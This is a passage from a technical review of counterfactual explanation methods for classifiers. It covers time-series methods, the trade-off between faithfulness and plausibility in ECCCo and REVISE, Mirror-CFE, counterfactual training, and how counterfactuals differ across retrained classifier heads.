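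Yamaguchi, Ueno and colleagues (2026) present a related method in *学習可能な変形区間を持つ時系列分類向け反事実説明*, a paper in Japanese. In a single optimisation, the method finds both the counterfactual and the intervals where it may differ from the input, with an upper limit on the number of intervals. Because the search learns the intervals, the method doesn't need a separate explainer to choose them, unlike the example-specific version of Glacier. It was tested on 35 UCR datasets.

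Local edits are not always the right goal. If an engine classifier relies on a vibration that lasts the whole recording, as the frequencies in FordA do, changing one short segment may leave most of the evidence in place. A broad change would then better reflect what the classifier relies on, even though it scores worse on sparsity.

### Comparison with searches in the input space

According to *What-If Explanations Over Time*, optimisers that edit readings directly, without a decoder, also often make small changes at many time steps unless they include strong temporal constraints. The resulting counterfactuals are close to the original series but hard to interpret.

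Other methods take their changes from real series. Native Guide finds the nearest training series that the classifier assigns to another class and copies part of it into the input. *Multi-SpaCE* uses the same kind of neighbour, but uses a genetic algorithm to choose which readings to copy. The algorithm evolves a population of 100 masks, each marking a set of readings, over 100 generations. It favours masks that change the predicted class, copy few readings in few separate segments, and produce a plausible series.

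In the *Multi-SpaCE* experiments, Native Guide and *Multi-SpaCE* both produced valid counterfactuals for every test series on all 15 univariate datasets (one value per time step). On GunPoint, the average L2 distance from the input was 2.31 for Native Guide, 2.27 for *Multi-SpaCE* and 4.02 for Glacier's latent search. Glacier's counterfactuals were closer to the input than Native Guide's on six of the eight datasets where Glacier ran, but its averages exclude the many series for which it failed. *Multi-SpaCE* needs about 10,000 predictions per explanation to achieve its reliability, because it evaluates 100 masks over 100 generations.

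Copying a segment from a neighbour can also go wrong when the two series are misaligned in time. If the neighbour's spike comes a few steps later than the input's, the copied segment may cut off one spike and begin another. The changes are local and each piece comes from real data, but the join between the pieces may look nothing like a real heartbeat.

In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026) address this problem without an autoencoder. They edit the readings by gradient descent and encourage a realistic shape over time by pulling the result towards several nearby series in the target class. They compare the series using soft-DTW, a differentiable form of dynamic time warping that allows for differences in timing.

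*Counterfactual explanation bake-off* (Li, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for univariate series on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, and found none that achieved all four. Some methods changed the prediction more reliably, while others stayed closer to the input or altered fewer readings. In the case studies, some counterfactuals changed the class but looked unnatural, particularly when the neighbouring series used as a guide was misaligned in time with the input.

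## Whether decoded counterfactuals describe the classifier

An unnatural counterfactual may result from a flawed search, but it may also accurately show what the classifier has learned. If a classifier labels meaningless speckles a 7 with high confidence, a method that always returns a realistic 7 hides that weakness. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to latent searches in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. In REVISE, the VAE learns from the data what a realistic 7 looks like, so the counterfactual can look sensible even if the classifier has learned something strange about 7s.

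### A nine turned into a seven

Validity alone cannot establish whether a counterfactual describes the classifier, because very different counterfactuals can all be valid. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that classified more than 90% of test digits correctly, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' feature search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut and colleagues' method, which greedily changes influential pixels until the classifier predicts a 7 with high confidence, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE returned the image that looked most like a real 7.

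The classifier gave all three images a high probability of being a 7, so each is a true example of what it classifies as a 7. REVISE's image shows that the classifier recognises a fairly normal 7, which its accuracy already suggested. A user who saw only that image would not learn that the classifier also classifies a barely altered 9 as a 7.

### Samples from the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real data of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier has learned for that class. An ordinary classifier does not provide such a distribution, so they construct one from its logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. They define the energy of an input as

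U(x, y') = −(logit of the target class y' at x)

Inputs with low energy are those that the classifier associates most strongly with the target class. To draw a sample, they start from a random input and repeat

x ← x − (ε²/2) · ∇U(x, y') + ε · r

where r is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient lowers the energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending at the same point. After 500 steps, they keep the result as one sample x̂. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from n such samples:

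(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖x' − x̂ᵢ‖

Implausibility is the same average distance, but measured to real training examples of the target class instead of the samples. For images, a measure of structural dissimilarity replaces Euclidean distance.

### ECCCo

Their own method, ECCCo, searches the original features by default and minimises

ℓ(f(x'), y') + λ₁ · d(x, x') + λ₂ · U(x', y') + λ₃ · Ω(x')

The first two terms are the classification loss and input distance that REVISE also uses.

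The energy term captures something the classification loss does not, because the loss depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of −5 and −9 give the target class a probability of 98%, and so do logits of 9 and 5. The energy is 5 in the first case and −9 in the second, so this term favours inputs that strongly resemble the target class over inputs that resemble it weakly and the other class even less.

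The last term penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction. Held-out labelled examples determine how much probability a class needs to count as a reasonable label. If the threshold is 0.3, an input with class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has two reasonable labels, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 has one. The penalty Ω is a smooth measure of how far the number of reasonable labels exceeds a chosen limit, so the search can follow its gradient away from ambiguous inputs.

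A variant, ECCCo+, searches a latent space from principal component analysis (PCA), with as many components as REVISE's VAE has numbers in its code.

### Results on housing data and digits

The table shows results on the California Housing data for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which are classifiers that also learn to generate realistic data. The averages include only valid counterfactuals, and lower values are better.

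| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descent | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With the ordinary networks, REVISE scored slightly better on faithfulness than feature descent, which uses no generative model. The difference was about one standard deviation. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the two methods scored almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.10. These results give no evidence that a VAE makes counterfactuals less faithful than a plain search does.

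ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by 9% compared with feature descent, but increased implausibility by 72%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the energy term. Unfaithfulness was 3.70 without the uncertainty term and 4.03 without the energy term.

Comparing the two classifiers supports the objection better. ECCCo's implausibility fell from 1.94 to 0.69 when the classifier had also learned to generate data, whereas REVISE's was 0.58 for one classifier and 0.59 for the other. Someone judging the classifiers by the realism of REVISE's counterfactuals would notice no difference between them.

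The PCA latent space usually did little harm to faithfulness, and it improved plausibility. It made ECCCo slightly less faithful to the ordinary networks and slightly more faithful to the joint energy models. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that fragile classifiers respond to small variations that the main components leave out. But validity sometimes fell sharply. On German Credit, only 39% of ECCCo+'s counterfactuals were valid, compared with at least 95% for ECCCo.

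REVISE also had low validity, at 74% for the ordinary housing ensemble and 62% for the joint energy one, while ECCCo and feature descent reached 100%. Every method used the same kind of optimiser settings within a dataset, and REVISE's MNIST images improved with larger steps, so the settings may have caused some of its failures.

On MNIST, the unfaithfulness scores for the ordinary network ranged from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE. This 2% gap is larger than the variation between runs, but it is too small to conclude much about images.

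### Limits of the measure

Drawing the samples requires the classifier's gradient, so the measure cannot score explanations of a random forest. Computing the energy requires only logits, and Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that a gradient-free search could use the energy as a penalty.

The samples also depend on more than the classifier's decisions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy. If that amount varies from input to input, it changes where the samples end up. Two classifiers with identical predictions could therefore give the same counterfactual different faithfulness scores.

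An ordinary classifier's logits may not peak near the data. In the worked example with two features, the target logit can be written as 2.1 − x₁ − x₂, which keeps rising as the features fall. Unless something limits the features' range, the samples move towards minus infinity, and every reasonable counterfactual is about equally far from them.

The sampling settings make this more likely. For a gradient step of size 1, the exact procedure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Altmeyer and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.01, a common shortcut, so their samples gather where the target logit is highest instead of covering everything the classifier associates with the class.

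Averaging distances creates another problem. Suppose the samples form three tight clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. A point in the empty middle has an average distance of 0.58, while a point inside a cluster has an average distance of 0.67. The measure therefore gives the middle the better score, although the classifier's distribution contains nothing there. Implausibility has the same flaw.

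The low unfaithfulness scores published for one version of ECCCo seem to come from a difference in scoring, not from better counterfactuals. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried this version, which directly penalises distance from the samples, and its unfaithfulness on the ordinary housing ensemble was only 1.23. With that penalty switched off, it should be the same as ECCCo without the energy term. The two do have the same average cost and implausibility scores, but unfaithfulness is 1.24 for the version with the penalty switched off and 4.05 for ECCCo without the energy term.

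### A definition that needs only predictions

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines faithfulness by two properties, without using gradients or logits. Consistency is whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is whether the other inputs that an input's explanation applies to get the same prediction as that input, even if they were given different explanations.

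An explanation that presents x' as the closest point to x with a different class implies that every nearer point has the same class as x. Its sufficiency is the share of these nearer inputs that do have x's class, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in practice.

This definition can favour a latent search. In the worked example, the latent search moved (2, 1) to (0.9, 1.2), a distance of 1.12. Some points within that distance of the input have the other class, because the boundary is only 0.64 away. But if all the inputs that arise in practice lie on the line of decoded points, the only ones within that distance have codes between 1.5 and 2.5, and the classifier gives them the same class as the input, apart from the endpoint on the boundary. The counterfactual from feature descent, (1.55, 0.55), is closer to the input than any point on the line, so there are no points to check.

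With images, the region may contain too few real examples to give a reliable estimate. The result also depends on the population the classifier is used on. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two populations with different proportions of high earners, the consistency of all four explainers they tested, including a counterfactual one, differed between the populations.

A high faithfulness score can also hide flaws in the generative model behind an explanation. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time series with generated counterfactuals, warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the measure less meaningful. Its generator's uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated on the same groups of data where its explanations scored as most faithful, so the paper reports how well the generator fits the data separately from faithfulness.

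### Recourse and auditing

A profile that is faithful to the classifier but impossible to attain is of little use to a rejected loan applicant. *Counterfactual Training* favors plausible advice because applicants who follow it should end up resembling people who repaid their loans. For this purpose, a counterfactual should be valid, plausible and actionable. Its realism can come from a VAE, provided that the bank's classifier would approve the new profile.

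A plausible counterfactual can still change the input more than is needed to change the classifier's decision. On Give Me Some Credit, with an ordinary ensemble, the sum of absolute changes averaged 4.54 for REVISE and 1.20 for feature descent. Some of the extra change may help the applicant become a safer borrower, and some may be reconstruction error.

An auditor checking whether the classifier has learned something wrong, or an applicant contesting a refusal, needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Even an absurd counterfactual is useful to them, because it shows an input the classifier accepts. If the classifier gives too much weight to marital status, a realistic counterfactual that changes seven related features may hide this.

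An auditor can run a plausible method and a faithful one on the same cases. If both return similar profiles, the pattern the classifier has learned for a good borrower probably resembles the data. If only the plausible method returns a sensible profile, its realism probably comes from the generative model.

### Using the classifier as the encoder

*Looking in the mirror* tries to make image counterfactuals more faithful by removing the separate encoder. Its method, Mirror-CFE, uses the features just before the classifier's final layer as the code. That layer is linear, so with two classes the boundary in this space is flat. If w · z + b is the score for the target class minus the score for the original class, Mirror-CFE moves the code straight towards the boundary and out the other side:

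z(k) = z0 − 2k · (w · z0 + b) / ‖w‖² · w, with k between 0 and 1

The code reaches the boundary at k = 0.5. At k = 1, as in Bender and Morik's one-step edit, it is the mirror image of z0 and the score has the opposite sign. A target probability of 5% therefore becomes 95%. Decoding many values of k animates the change without a gradient search. With more than two classes, an optimiser has to adjust the end point because the other classes also affect the probabilities.

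The decoder still has to learn what images look like. Its training rewards realistic images and good reconstruction, and penalises any difference between the intended code and the code the classifier computes from the decoded image. Another term keeps distances between images roughly proportional to distances between their codes. Without this term, a simple penalty on pixel changes led the decoder to add invisible noise that changed the class.

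The classifier's final features lack the fine detail needed for larger images, so the decoder also receives features from earlier layers. A heat map limits where those earlier features can change.

The researchers blurred each counterfactual and classified it again to detect adversarial changes. On MNIST, 99% of the Mirror-CFE counterfactuals taken just past the decision boundary were still classified as the target class after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT, a method that learns to transform the codes of a generative model. On faces, fewer of Mirror-CFE's counterfactuals were classified as the target class before blurring (94% against 100%), but more were afterwards (87% against 81%).

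The comparison with REVISE is less useful because REVISE was probably run with poor settings. Its validity on MNIST was 2%, while a similar latent search reached 83% in experiments by Cao and colleagues.

The blur test also misses some problems. On the clothing and blood cell datasets, 99% of the counterfactuals on each passed the test, but the researchers described most of the example counterfactuals taken just past the boundary as adversarial. Moving further past the boundary, to k = 1, made the changes easier to see.

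On average, the classifier's confidence in the decoded images was within 3 percentage points of the intended value, which the researchers present as evidence of faithfulness. They measured this only for Mirror-CFE, because the other methods have no intended code to match. The decoder's training also directly rewards this match. A close match does not show that the visible changes are the ones that affected the classifier's decision.

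Mirror-CFE needs a new decoder for each classifier. It also depends on a pooling layer that is common in convolutional networks but rare in transformers.

### Changing the classifier

If a faithful counterfactual looks absurd, the fault may lie in the classifier, and *Counterfactual Training* tries to correct it there. During training, it generates counterfactuals for some of the examples and adds this term to the usual classification loss:

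λ · ( U(x⁺, y') − U(x', y') )

where x⁺ is a real example of the target class and x' is a counterfactual. Minimising the term strengthens the classifier's association between the real example and the class, and weakens the association between the counterfactual and the class. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects increasingly cancel out. The method also saves points from early in each search, where no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the classifier to keep giving them their original label.

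For features that a person cannot change, such as age, the method copies the counterfactual's value into x⁺, so the added term never penalises an unrealistic value. The classifier then has to separate realistic from unrealistic profiles by their other features. The researchers proved that, under some assumptions about the data, this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to the unchangeable features relative to the others.

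The table compares the method with ordinary training. Cost is the average sum of changes when some features are fixed, and validity is measured in searches with no fixed features.

| Dataset | Fall in implausibility | Fall in cost | Valid: ordinary training | Valid: counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 4% | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | 11% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card clients | 10% | −18% | 100% | 72% |
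| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | 6% | −35% | 100% | 100% |

Neither change on Adult was statistically significant, perhaps because its many categorical features made it hard to generate valid counterfactuals during training. On the credit card and MNIST data, counterfactuals were further from the original inputs because some small, unrealistic changes no longer altered the classifier's prediction. Validity fell for a similar reason, although longer searches can recover some of the loss.

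These tests used ECCCo to generate counterfactuals both during training and afterwards, so the gains may be smaller with other methods. The new classifiers were much more resistant to adversarial attacks. Their ordinary accuracy was mostly unchanged, but it fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit, where the classifier also became more sensitive to age, the opposite of what the researchers intended.

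A bank could apply the method to only the last half of a classifier's training. As with VCNet, the new counterfactuals would not explain the old classifier's refusals. The choice of fixed features can also be unfair. If a bank fixes age, the classifier may rely more on education, which some applicants find much harder to change than others.

### Similar classifiers with different counterfactuals

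Even a small change to a classifier can affect its counterfactuals. Gemou and colleagues kept a pretrained encoder fixed and repeatedly trained only the classifier head, the linear layer that turns the encoder's output into a prediction. They used the same data and settings each time and changed only the random starting weights. For each head, they ran the same gradient search within a fixed distance of the original code and counted how often the prediction changed. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest values across heads, in percentage points.

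| Data | Encoder | Gap in accuracy | Gap in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| MNIST | ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 2 | 22 |
| Film posters and plots | ViT and RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

The heads' boundaries lie in different places among the same codes. Stronger regularisation, which keeps a head's weights small, moved the boundary further from the average code and lowered the flip rate but hardly changed accuracy. An auditor therefore cannot assume that counterfactuals for one version of a classifier still apply after retraining, even if the accuracy is the same.

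A VAE trained only on the data would be the same for all of these heads, so any difference between their counterfactuals would have to come from the search, the only step that uses the classifier.

Gemou and colleagues never decoded the codes, so their experiments do not show how large that difference would be in decoded images or text. They also used only linear heads and a limited search distance. A low flip rate could mean that the boundary was just beyond that distance, in which case a longer search might have found similar counterfactuals for every head.
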